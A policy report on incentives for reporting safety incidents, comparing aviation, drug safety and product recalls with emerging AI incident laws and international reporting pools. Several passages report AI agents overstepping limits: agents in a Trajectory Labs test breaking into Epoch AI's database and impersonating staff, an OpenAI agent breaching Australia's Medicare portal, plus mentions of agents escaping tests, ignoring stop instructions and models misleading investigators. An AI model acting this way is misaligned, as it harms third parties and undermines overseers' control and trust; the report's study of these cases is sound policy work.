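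Under Article 16, an employer may not penalise staff for what they report. National authorities may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learn of only through a report. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional care. Each organisation must consult its staff and then write down how it applies these principles. Each country must name a body to which employees can complain if an employer breaks them.

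National criminal law can override the rule on proceedings, which weakens the protection. A controller has more reason to hesitate before reporting a near miss in a country where prosecutors open a case after every serious event than in one where prosecutors are cautious. Reporting rates can therefore differ between countries under the same regulation.

Outside the EU, protection depends on how each state applies Annex 19, ICAO's standards on safety management. Since November 2019, the standards have barred states from using voluntary safety reports in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against staff or companies, and from releasing the reports to the public. A state can make an exception if the facts point to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime. It can also release a report if it decides that the benefit to justice or safety outweighs the harm to future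 reporting. ICAO only recommends the same protection for mandatory reports, so a court may be able to use a report that a pilot had to file.

The large number of European reports is weak evidence that just culture works. The regulation protected reporters and at the same time lengthened the list of events they had to report, so the number would probably have risen even without the protection.

### Companies have strict duties, doctors have weak ones

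Drug companies in the EU can be fined up to 5% of their EU turnover if they neglect their duties to monitor safety. Doctors face almost no penalty anywhere for failing to report, so the 20 minutes it takes to fill in a form can be enough to deter them. Even where the law requires doctors to report, as in France, authorities rarely enforce it, and the French hospital described earlier reported few of its cases.

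Companies can also fail to look for possible side effects. In 2012, British inspectors found that the drug company Roche had not assessed about 80,000 reports from a support programme for American patients to see whether they described side effects. About 15,000 of them mentioned a death, although many of the patients were seriously ill and may have died of their disease. European regulators later concluded that the reports did not change their view of the medicines, but nobody could have known that while the reports were unread. EU rules now partly require companies to look for cases. For example, companies must search the medical literature at least once a week, and inspectors check their systems.

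Researchers have run randomised trials with doctors, and these are the only evidence in this section that can clearly show cause. Figueiras and colleagues (2006), in *An educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions*, divided northern Portugal into 15 areas and chose four at random. They offered the 1,388 doctors in those four areas a one-hour visit about why and how to report, and offered the 5,063 doctors elsewhere nothing. Reporting in the four areas rose to about ten times the rate in the others. Because there were so few areas, the true effect could have been anywhere from about four to 28 times. The effect was strongest in the first four months and then faded.

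The form of the training matters too. *Workshops and telephone interventions to improve adverse drug reaction reporting* (Herdeiro and colleagues, 2012) describes another trial that randomised groups of Portuguese health professionals. Workshops raised reporting about fourfold over the next 20 months, while telephone calls made no significant difference.

Small rewards may also help. *A small economic inducement to stimulate increased reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Bäckström and Mjörndal, 2006) describes giving Swedish health workers two lottery tickets for each report. Reports rose by 59% in the area with the tickets and stayed level in a comparison area. This evidence is weaker than that from the Portuguese trials because the study compared only two areas, and something else could have changed in one of them.

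If a country trains its doctors every few years, its reports could rise and fall on the same schedule even if its medicines don't change. Comparing countries therefore requires knowing when each last ran a training campaign. The trials also leave the main question about companies unanswered, because they changed doctors' knowledge but not what doctors stood to lose, and no comparable trial has tested immunity.

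### Fines for late reports on products

American law requires companies to report a potentially dangerous defect to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of having information that reasonably supports the conclusion that one exists. It also treats a company as knowing what a reasonable company in its position would have known, so a firm that ignores its customers' complaints cannot use its lack of knowledge as an excuse. This second rule is the "duty to look" in the second table.

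The fines are modest for a large company. In 2023, the exercise company Peloton agreed to pay a $19 million fine over a treadmill that could pull people underneath it. By the time Peloton reported the problem, it had heard of more than 150 incidents, one of which killed a child. Part of the fine was for shipping treadmills after the recall. Peloton had expected the recall to reduce its revenue by $165 million in one quarter, more than eight times the fine. A fine of that size would not make reporting a problem cheaper than hiding it, even if the company were certain to be caught, though lawsuits and bad publicity add to the cost of hiding.

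Prosecutors can also charge individuals. In 2025, a court sentenced two executives to more than three years in prison for failing to report dehumidifiers that could catch fire. They were the first individuals in the United States convicted of failing to report a product defect. Such cases may deter silence more than fines do, because an executive can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

None of this shows that penalties increase reporting, because nobody knows how many companies would not have reported without them. Even the sharp rise in the maximum fine that Congress passed in 2008 is hard to use as a test, since the same law also changed product testing and opened a public database of complaints.

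### What AI companies stand to lose

The penalties for not reporting an AI incident differ widely between jurisdictions. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

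If a report costs a company 2 million, the Californian penalty is too small to make reporting worthwhile, even if the authorities discover every hidden incident. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of up to €600 million, and even a 1% chance of that fine would outweigh the cost of reporting. Actual fines are usually well below the maximum, but the company may still have a much stronger reason to report to the European authorities than to the Californian ones.

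Other laws add little pressure. Fischer and Presta write that companies are mostly not liable when their agents break into other people's systems, because the main American hacking law requires proof that someone intended the intrusion. Immunity is less attractive to a company that faces little liability. For AI developers, the main deterrent to reporting is probably embarrassment, which a safe harbour can reduce only if it also keeps the report confidential.

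Embarrassment can also encourage disclosure if the facts are likely to come out anyway. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October test in which the evaluation company Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break into the database and impersonated staff. No regulator asked for a report, but both organisations published detailed accounts on the same day. Neely thinks each did so because it was certain the other would. That fits the model, with a chance of discovery close to 100%. But it is one case, and Neely acknowledges that both organisations had their reputations to think about.

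### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows both problems, looking for incidents and reporting them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

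| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute had been told | 92 |
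| 23 September | The prime minister told the public | 96 |

OpenAI found the breach only when it looked back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Up to 54 of the 83 days before it told anyone in Australia passed before it found the breach, and the other 29 passed afterward. It then emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, describing a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified. OpenAI offered to brief the agency and said it had found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

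The length of OpenAI's delay depends on whether it is counted from the breach or from its discovery. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports the Australian government's complaint that the company waited nearly three months, counted from the breach. Fischer and Presta count from the discovery and get a month. Both figures are right, but companies' average delays can't be compared if some are counted from the breach and others from the discovery.

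OpenAI apologised on 28 September. It wrote in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it "should have handled our response better". According to Fischer and Presta, the company admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that a week later OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded to Australian lawmakers that the company had botched the matter.

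The documents don't show whether OpenAI weighed the consequences of staying silent, and a wish to get the facts right is a plausible explanation for the month's delay. A safe harbour with a time limit would still have given it a reason to hurry. Under the ten-day rule that applies to American pilots, OpenAI would have had to report by 22 August. Neither that rule nor the deadlines in the AI laws would have shortened the time before OpenAI found the breach. To do that, a law would have to require companies to review what their agents do within a set time.

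The government's delay also matters. Services Australia took a day and a half to notice the email and nine days to inform the officials responsible for AI and cybersecurity. A company that wants to report needs to know whom to tell, and a named contact who is on duty is much better than a general inbox.

### Employees, users and victims

If companies hesitate to report, other people can do it for them. Employees are best placed because they can see failures that outsiders can't, but they risk their jobs. California's SB 53 protects staff whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. FPF's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists these protections among the differences from New York's law, which instead makes developers register and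 disclose corporate information. In the EU, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

In the model, protecting employees who report raises the chance that a hidden incident is discovered. If ten employees know about an incident and each has a 1 in 50 chance of reporting it without protection, the chance that at least one reports it is 18%. If protection raises each employee's chance to 1 in 10, the combined chance rises to 65%. This assumes that each employee decides independently, which colleagues rarely do. California's protection may therefore influence companies more than its fines do, although an employee of a developer in New York may have less reason to report.

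According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's office must set up a mechanism for both developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. The form includes a question about why the event qualifies, which will be hard for outsiders to answer. For example, someone whose website an agent has attacked can't know whether the agent deceived its developer.

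The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, wants incident reporting to depend much less on developers. Its memo about New York's law, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), argues that the developer of a model anyone can download often cannot see what goes wrong with it. The memo calls for reports from everyone in the supply chain, including the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. As an example of what a law about frontier developers would miss, it cites University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a self-spreading computer worm.

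Matias and Zhang also think the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. They propose infrastructure that makes reports easier to file, and strong rules for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. A company's honest report could then be wrong because its model gave a false account of what happened.

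Reports from outsiders also have weaknesses. Victims and users, like journalists, mostly notice visible failures. Rivals and activists may file weak reports to damage a company. Medicine has accepted reports from the public for decades, but analysts have to record who sent each one. If pooled AI incident reports included the same information, analysts could compare developers' reports separately from users' reports.

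### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, GovAI published a brief by Zaheed Kara on how governments should fix their reporting rules. Kara notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, the companies, their victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already required reporting. Each of his seven recommendations would affect the reporter's choice in a different way.

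| Recommendation | Likely effect on the choice |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Silence about them becomes an offence |
| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | The duty would cover cases like the Medicare breach |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | A company can no longer write the only account, but a report costs it more |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Victims can identify the source, so discovery becomes more likely |
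| Specify which data developers must preserve | Missing records no longer protect a company |
| Pilot safe harbours | Early, candid reports cost less |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Reports become more useful, but each creates more work |

The recommendations have conflicting effects on reporting. A company that reports under this system can expect outside investigators, a repair plan and follow-up checks, which add to the burden that the safe harbour is supposed to reduce. The recommendations would work best together if investigators were just as likely to come when someone else exposed the incident, so that a company couldn't avoid them by staying silent. None of the seven recommendations explicitly requires companies to search their logs, although preserved data would let an investigator show later that a company could have found the failure.

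A pilot programme could also produce evidence that aviation never collected on whether a safe harbour increases reporting. Too few companies train frontier models to divide them at random into two groups, but thousands build products on those models. A regulator could offer the safe harbour to a random half of 400 such companies for a year and then compare how many incidents each half reports. It would also have to audit a sample of logs from both groups, because one group might report more incidents only because it had more failures.

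### Other safe harbours for AI

Proposals for legal protection go back further. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argues that protecting developers from liability for what they report could overcome their reluctance to disclose. It also suggests that developers pay a bond before joining a voluntary scheme and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. They would then lose money by dropping out, even if no law required them to report. This again depends on someone noticing bad faith before the money is returned.

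The American government has begun to discuss legal protection for the targets of AI-powered attacks. Its AI task force met on 12 November 2026 and considered how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to share details of attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the task force adopted no rule.

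The United States already has a narrower safe harbour, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from liability when they share technical signs of cyberattacks, or defences against them, with each other or the government. The protection was due to expire on 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The law is much less suited to a developer that wants to admit its own model sent a false tip to the police than to a power company that wants to describe an AI-powered attack, because the false tip involves no cyberattack.

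Repeated short extensions of a safe harbour are a problem in themselves. A safe harbour reduces the legal risk of reporting only if companies expect it to last as long as the lawsuits they fear, and lawyers are unlikely to rely on one that may end next month.

### Does immunity protect the careless?

Suppose a company can save 3 million by skipping safety tests. If a full safe harbour means that reporting the resulting failure costs only 0.5 million, the company still gains 2.5 million by skipping them. Aviation deals with this by excluding accidents, gross negligence and repeat offenders from protection. Those exclusions are necessary, but they make protection less certain. Someone deciding whether to report a mistake has to guess whether a prosecutor will later call it gross negligence, and this worry will often be greatest for the people who have the most to report.

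Immunity is also easier to justify for a pilot than for a company. A pilot who takes risks may die in a crash, so he or she has a strong reason to be careful whatever the law says. A company's managers are usually not endangered by their product. For AI developers, it would make sense to protect individual employees broadly and companies narrowly. For instance, a company's fine could be reduced for late discovery but not for skipping required tests. Neither protection needs to stop victims from claiming compensation.

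Confidentiality can also leave victims uninformed. Australians heard about the Medicare breach because their government decided to tell them. If OpenAI had reported it to a confidential system that published only anonymous summaries, Australians might never have learned which portal was breached. In the invented dosing case, parents would need to know at once that an app had given their child too much medicine. A confidential system therefore needs a separate duty to warn the people affected that no promise to the reporter can override.

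Publicity can hurt the companies that report most candidly. If a developer reports the most incidents because it checks its logs most thoroughly, and newspapers write about it, it has a reason to check less the next year. Regulators could reduce this effect by publishing who found each incident. If one developer had found 38 of its 40 incidents itself and outsiders had found three of another's four, readers would get a very different impression of the two companies than they would from the totals alone.

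### Two channels, and what they cost

The usual reply to these objections is to have two reporting channels. One is confidential and meant for learning. It covers near misses and honest mistakes, with protection for the reporter and lessons published without names. The other is mandatory and meant for accountability. It covers serious harm, and companies are named and can be penalized. In American aviation, pilots send confidential reports to NASA, while accidents are reported to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates in public.

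Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend a similar mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It discusses how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels, and whether a regulator or another government body should run the system. NASA's role suggests that the learning channel should be run by a body that can't punish anyone.

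The two channels make reports harder to compare. Suppose a country's learning channel has 12 reports and its accountability channel has 10. The country had 12 reported events if the learning channel includes every event in the accountability channel, and 22 if it includes none of them. Once the learning channel has removed names and places, nobody can tell how many events overlap.

Countries may also differ in which events companies must report and which they may report voluntarily. In this invented example, two countries have the same 100 events, and companies report every mandatory event but only a third of the rest.

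| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Events above the mandatory threshold | 10 | 40 |
| Reports in the accountability channel | 10 | 40 |
| Reports in the learning channel | 30 | 20 |
| All reports | 40 | 60 |

Country B looks four times as dangerous in the accountability channel but safer in the learning channel. Adding the channels together narrows the gap, but the totals still differ by half because mandatory reporting brings in more reports than voluntary reporting.

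The body that runs the learning channel could fix the double counting by checking each report against the accountability channel before it removes the names, and marking any that appear in both. The threshold is harder to fix afterwards, so countries could agree on a short list of events that must always be reported, and compare only those. They would still exchange lessons from the learning channel, without ranking anyone by the number of reports in it.

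## Why governments share reports or hold them back

Governments can underreport too. A national authority that has received every report from its doctors and companies may still forward them late, forward only some, or forward none. Like a company, a government weighs the tourism, exports and reputation it may lose by reporting against the risk that others will find out anyway. Usually no court can fine a state for withholding reports.

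### What a country risks by reporting an outbreak

Infectious disease is the clearest example, because other countries often respond to news of an outbreak by closing their borders. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds almost every country, require governments to tell the WHO about outbreaks that could spread abroad. In 2002 the treaty covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in southern China in November of that year, and the treaty did not require China to report it. The WHO received its first official report in February 2003.

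The current version, in force since 2007, is much broader. Governments must always notify four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that this duty applies however few cases there are. For any other event that might matter abroad, officials answer four questions:

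- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing its assessment. Countries must always ask these questions about diseases such as cholera and Ebola.

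Governments can disagree about what "significant" means. Suppose 12 people in a remote mountain town develop pneumonia and doctors can't find the cause. The event is clearly unusual. One government may decide that it isn't yet serious and that few travellers visit the town, while another would answer yes to all four questions about the same patients.

Governments have a reason to hold reports back because other countries can respond with trade and travel restrictions. Peru reported a cholera epidemic promptly in 1991, and other countries banned its fish and fruit. A widely cited estimate puts its losses from embargoes and lost tourism at $770 million. South Africa told the WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, on 24 November 2021. Within two days, Britain, the EU and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. Dutch laboratories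 later found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it was in Europe before South Africa reported it.

Such restrictions can be reasonable, since a government that knows little about a new virus may want to buy time. But they show other countries that having a laboratory good enough to detect a virus can be expensive. Suppose reporting an outbreak would cost a country $900 million in lost travel and trade. If it stays silent, there is a 50% chance that the outbreak dies out unnoticed and a 50% chance that it becomes known later and costs $1.4 billion. Silence then costs $700 million on average, $200 million less than reporting. If an early warning would save other countries $3 billion, reporting would be far better for the world as a whole but worse for the country that reports.

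The treaty tries to change this calculation by making discovery more likely and limiting the punishment. The WHO can act on unofficial sources, such as news stories, and ask a government to confirm them, and governments must report cases that travellers bring in. If these measures raised the chance of discovery from 50% to 75%, silence would cost $1.05 billion, more than reporting. To limit the punishment, the treaty requires a country that significantly disrupts travel or trade to explain its scientific reasons to the WHO, which can ask it to reconsider. However, the WHO can't fine a country that refuses, and it has no fund to compensate countries like Peru.

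### What holds the three pools together

The WHO's medicines programme relies mostly on benefits to encourage members to report, because the Uppsala Monitoring Centre has no power to fine a country that sends no reports. Members can search VigiBase and hear early, often informally, about possible dangers that other members have noticed. They also get training and two pieces of software, VigiFlow for collecting and managing reports and VigiLyze for analysing them. The training and software can be the most valuable benefit for a poor country, because they give it a working national system, and the reports it collects for its own use are already in the right format to send on. Governments also risk little by reporting a side effect, because the suspected medicine often comes from a foreign company and other countries do not ban a country's exports over its patients' side effects.

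Aviation combines a treaty duty with inspections. ICAO audits how well each state oversees its airlines, airports and accident investigations, and publishes the scores. After a 2015 audit found serious gaps in how Thailand certified its airlines, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. They were punishing weak oversight, unlike in South Africa's case, where the trouble began because oversight was good. Audits do less to ensure that every report arrives. Auditors can check whether a state has a procedure for sending reports to ICAO, but the gaps in ADREP show that having a procedure isn't enough.

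In 2010, ICAO's member states agreed on principles that they should use shared safety information to improve safety and not to gain a commercial advantage. States that break the principles may lose access to the information. Without such a rule, a country might fear that a rival airline would mention its airline's near misses in an advertisement.

Safety Gate has the strongest legal basis, because EU members must report serious risks and the European Commission can take a country to court for breaking EU law. But a government that doesn't inspect products may have no risks to report, so Greece didn't necessarily break any rule by issuing no alerts in 2025. Countries that do inspect have little reason to hide what they find, because many dangerous products come from outside the EU and an alert about an imported product rarely embarrasses the country that tested it.

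The Commission shares some of this information beyond Europe. Since 2006 it has sent alerts about Chinese-made products to the Chinese authorities, who try to trace the manufacturers and report back on what they did. Under an arrangement signed in 2018, the Commission and Canada can exchange selected information about dangerous products. Neither China nor Canada is a full member of the system. Giving China the information it needs to act on its own factories requires much less trust than opening the whole database would.

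### Copies, summaries or queries

How much a government has to trust the others also depends on where the reports are kept. VigiBase and ADREP hold copies of national records in a central pool. Countries could instead send only summaries, such as totals by type of incident. VigiAccess, the public website for VigiBase, similarly shows how many reports mention each reaction but not the reports themselves.

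A third design leaves the records at home and sends the question to them. The European Medicines Agency uses it in DARWIN EU, a network of about 30 hospitals, registries and other holders of health records. Suppose the agency wants to know how often patients develop liver failure after taking a certain medicine:

1. Each data holder has already converted its records into a common format.
2. A coordinating centre writes one program that finds the patients who took the medicine and counts those with liver failure.
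3. Each holder runs the program on its own computers.
4. The holders return totals to the centre, usually withholding counts below five so that nobody can recognise a patient.

Health records include patients who took a medicine without harm, so they can be used to calculate the share of patients who were harmed. VigiBase can't be used this way because it lacks the total number of patients who took the medicine. Incident reports kept in their own countries would have the same gap unless each country also held figures on use.

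The designs can give different totals for the same events. Suppose country A has 12 reports about one AI model, country B has nine and country C has four, and five of B's events are also in A's reports, so there are 20 events in all. If all three countries copy their reports to a pool, analysts can compare the contents, remove the five duplicates and get 20. With summaries, they can only add up the totals and get 25. With a query that withholds small counts, C's answer is "fewer than five", so analysts get a range of 22 to 25, which doesn't include the true number.

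| | Copy reports to a pool | Send summaries | Send a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the country | Individual reports, usually without names | Totals chosen in advance | Totals that answer one question |
| Confidentiality | One break-in at the pool can expose every country's reports | Little to steal | Little to steal, but each country must check what the program does |
| Removing duplicates | Analysts compare the reports | Impossible from the totals | Possible with shared reference numbers |
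| Re-coding old reports | The pool does it once for everyone | Each country must count again | Each country runs the new rules on its own reports |

Shared reference numbers would fix much of the problem with the third design. If A and B used the same number for the same event, each could scramble its numbers with a secret key they share and send the results to the coordinator. The coordinator would see that five of them match without learning what happened. But someone has to give both countries the same number, and for AI incidents this would normally have to be the developer.

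The coordinator can still use queries to re-code old reports. If the countries decide to separate break-ins from other unauthorised actions, the coordinator can send out a new program that sorts the old reports again. This works only if every country has kept the original narratives and the program handles each language equally well. Also, nobody outside a country can check its result, so a government that wanted to hide incidents could delete them before the query arrived.

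Withholding small counts would make rare failures much harder to notice. If 12 countries each had four reports of the same dangerous behaviour, each would answer "fewer than five", and the network might overlook 48 cases that would be immediately visible in a central pool.

### Proposals for AI in late 2026

The OECD has been working on a common form for AI incidents since before most governments showed an interest in one. In February 2026 its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, told a meeting in New Delhi that coordinated transparency and incident reporting was the most important safety infrastructure to build for frontier AI. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he thought the OECD's framework could develop into an international centre for responding to AI incidents. It remained undecided who would run such a centre and what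 legal authority it would have.

Heads of government took up the subject after the summer's break-ins. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal. The text, available in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), mentions AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" and asks governments to strengthen transparency, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". It doesn't define a serious incident or specify who would receive the reports. The first signatories included Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China. Two more countries had joined by late October.

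After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be very valuable in an emergency, for example if an AI agent from one country attacked the other's power grid and the first country's government wanted to make clear that nobody had ordered the attack. Other countries, though, would learn only what the two governments chose to tell them, because the channel isn't a shared pool of reports.

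Singapore has made the most concrete proposal for a pool. On 28 October Norway and Finland hosted an online meeting of leaders to follow up the September call. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested there that interested countries start a pilot for reporting AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), the countries would first agree on common incident categories and on what information to share, then look for secure ways to collect and exchange it. After testing what works, they would consider a wider scheme.

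Wong's pilot would differ from the laws described earlier in who reports. Most of what is known about the safety of frontier models comes from developers, and he wants to add the experience of governments, businesses and other users. The pilot would also include near misses and other events that no law requires them to report. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that participation would be voluntary and that exchanges should respect legitimate security and commercial sensitivities.

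The hosts' joint statement announced only that experts from interested countries would discuss how to improve AI safety, with no timetable. The hosts did not say that anyone had accepted the proposal. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway plans to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027. Norway may therefore keep the subject under discussion in its own region.

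On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed another text in Paris, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They recognised the value of aligning how they classify incidents and of quickly sharing information about serious cyber and AI control incidents. They also mentioned "precursor signals of serious harm", which could include near misses. They agreed only to explore whether an international mechanism would help and what it might cover. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacks teeth, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). That criticism is fair for incident reporting, since the declaration doesn't require anyone to send reports.

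Who signed may matter more than the wording. Britain, France and Japan signed in Paris, although they had not been among the first to sign the September call. Singapore, the government with the most detailed plan, did not sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google did not, nor did any Chinese developer.

Two weeks later, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His term ends in December 2026, so someone else will have to pursue the request. By early December, none of these multilateral efforts had produced a working exchange of reports.

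### Countries with developers and countries with users

The companies that train the most capable models are based in a few countries, while most countries have only users. Medicines also come from relatively few countries, but the doctor who sees a side effect works where the patient is. With AI, the people who see the harm are often in a different country from the people who can explain it. In the Medicare breach, the portal was Australian, but OpenAI had the records that showed what had happened.

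A government that hosts a large AI developer may withhold a report because it worries that other countries will restrict the developer's products. Italy's data protection authority, for example, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, less than two weeks after a leak of users' data, though it also had other privacy objections. A host government may also want to keep a newly discovered hacking method for its own intelligence services.

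A government whose country has AI users but no developers has less to protect. Its report about a foreign chatbot resembles a Safety Gate alert about an imported doll. It may still hesitate if the failure happened in one of its own ministries, or if it fears that the developer will withdraw from a small market. On balance, user countries will probably share more willingly than countries that host developers. A voluntary pool would then contain many reports of chatbots giving bad advice and few of agents escaping during tests. Anyone who assumed that the pool reflected how often each type of incident happens would underestimate how often agents escape.

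Reports from users can also make host countries more candid, just as the WHO's unofficial sources do for outbreaks. If 30 countries might each notice that an agent has probed their websites, the developer's government has less to gain from keeping quiet. This works only if those countries can recognise an attack by an AI agent and trace it, which many can't yet do. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reports that Guterres, speaking at Bridgetown, described huge gaps in countries' ability to deal with AI risks and called for common terminology and stronger national capacity to test AI systems under local conditions. Shared reporting software, like the medicines programme's VigiFlow, would be one practical way to help.

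AI incident reports can also be dangerous. Unlike a report of liver failure, a detailed account of how an agent broke out of its test environment could help someone repeat the incident. Cybersecurity researchers handle this risk by telling the software's maker first and publishing the details once a fix is available or a fixed period, often 90 days, has passed. An AI pool could similarly send a brief warning immediately, naming the model and the precautions to take, and withhold the method until the developer has fixed the fault.

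This routine has limits. A warning that leaves out the method may be too vague for a bank or hospital to tell whether it is exposed. If the fault is in a model that people have already downloaded, the developer can't repair every copy, so there may never be a safe date to publish.

Trade secrets are easier to handle, because other countries rarely need them. A government can warn that a model ignores instructions to stop without explaining how the company trained it. But some facts are secret and essential. In the Hugging Face breach, one of the models was more powerful than anything OpenAI had released, and a report that left this out would have hidden part of the danger. ICAO's rule against using safety information for commercial advantage would help among countries that trust each other. It would reassure the United States and China much less, since each would expect the other to study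 its reports for signs of progress. For them, a narrow exchange like the one between Safety Gate and China, limited to what the other side needs to act, seems more realistic than a common database.

### A few countries now or all of them later

Two of the three pools in this report started small. Ten countries joined the WHO's medicines programme in 1968, and the European Community had ten members when it set up the forerunner of Safety Gate in 1984. ICAO had a treaty from the beginning, but governments negotiated it in 1944, when they were planning a new system of air transport anyway.

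A small group of countries can start sharing reports sooner than a universal scheme, but it covers fewer incidents. Suppose a fault in AI agents causes 60 incidents a year worldwide, and analysts need five reports to recognise it. A group with 15% of the world's AI use would have nine of those incidents, and if its members reported 20% of them, the pool would receive 1.8 reports a year. A universal scheme would cover all 60, so even if its members reported only 10% because many of them lack the staff, it would receive six reports a year.

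| | Small group | Universal scheme, slow talks | Universal scheme, fast talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until it starts | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Reports per year | 1.8 | 6 | 6 |
| Years from start to the fifth report | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Years from today to the fifth report | 3.8 | 8.8 | 1.8 |

With these numbers, the universal scheme finds the fault first only if it is running within about three years. Guterres asked for a framework within one year, but governments usually need several more years to turn a framework into a working system.

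Governments can move faster after a disaster. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By the end of October, a convention was in force that requires countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect others. Waiting for a comparable AI disaster would be reckless, but if one happens, governments will probably use whatever reporting categories and channels already exist, which is another reason to test some beforehand.

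The small group's biggest weakness is the absence of the United States and China. Their absence would matter less if developers took part directly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Paris Declaration, and if they reported their incidents worldwide, the group would see far more than its own 15%. But a company can't promise this unconditionally, because its government might forbid it to share some reports on security grounds.

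Several small groups could also create a problem if each drew up its own categories. Someone would later have to build crosswalks between those of the Paris signatories, Singapore's partners and the Nordic and Baltic countries, with the losses described earlier. Wong has asked countries to build on existing work instead of duplicating it, and the OECD's form is the obvious place to start. Gomez and colleagues also found that countries have to agree on categories early, because no rule for when to alert other countries can work until those countries have defined the harms and someone holds the data to detect them.

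A small group also has to decide what to tell non-member countries. Withholding warnings would leave people there exposed to faults the group already knows about, but sharing every warning would give those countries less reason to join. The medicines programme has a workable compromise in which anyone can look up the totals in VigiAccess, but only members get the individual reports, the software and the early informal warnings. An AI group would need to share urgent warnings more freely, because a faulty model can reach every country on the same day.
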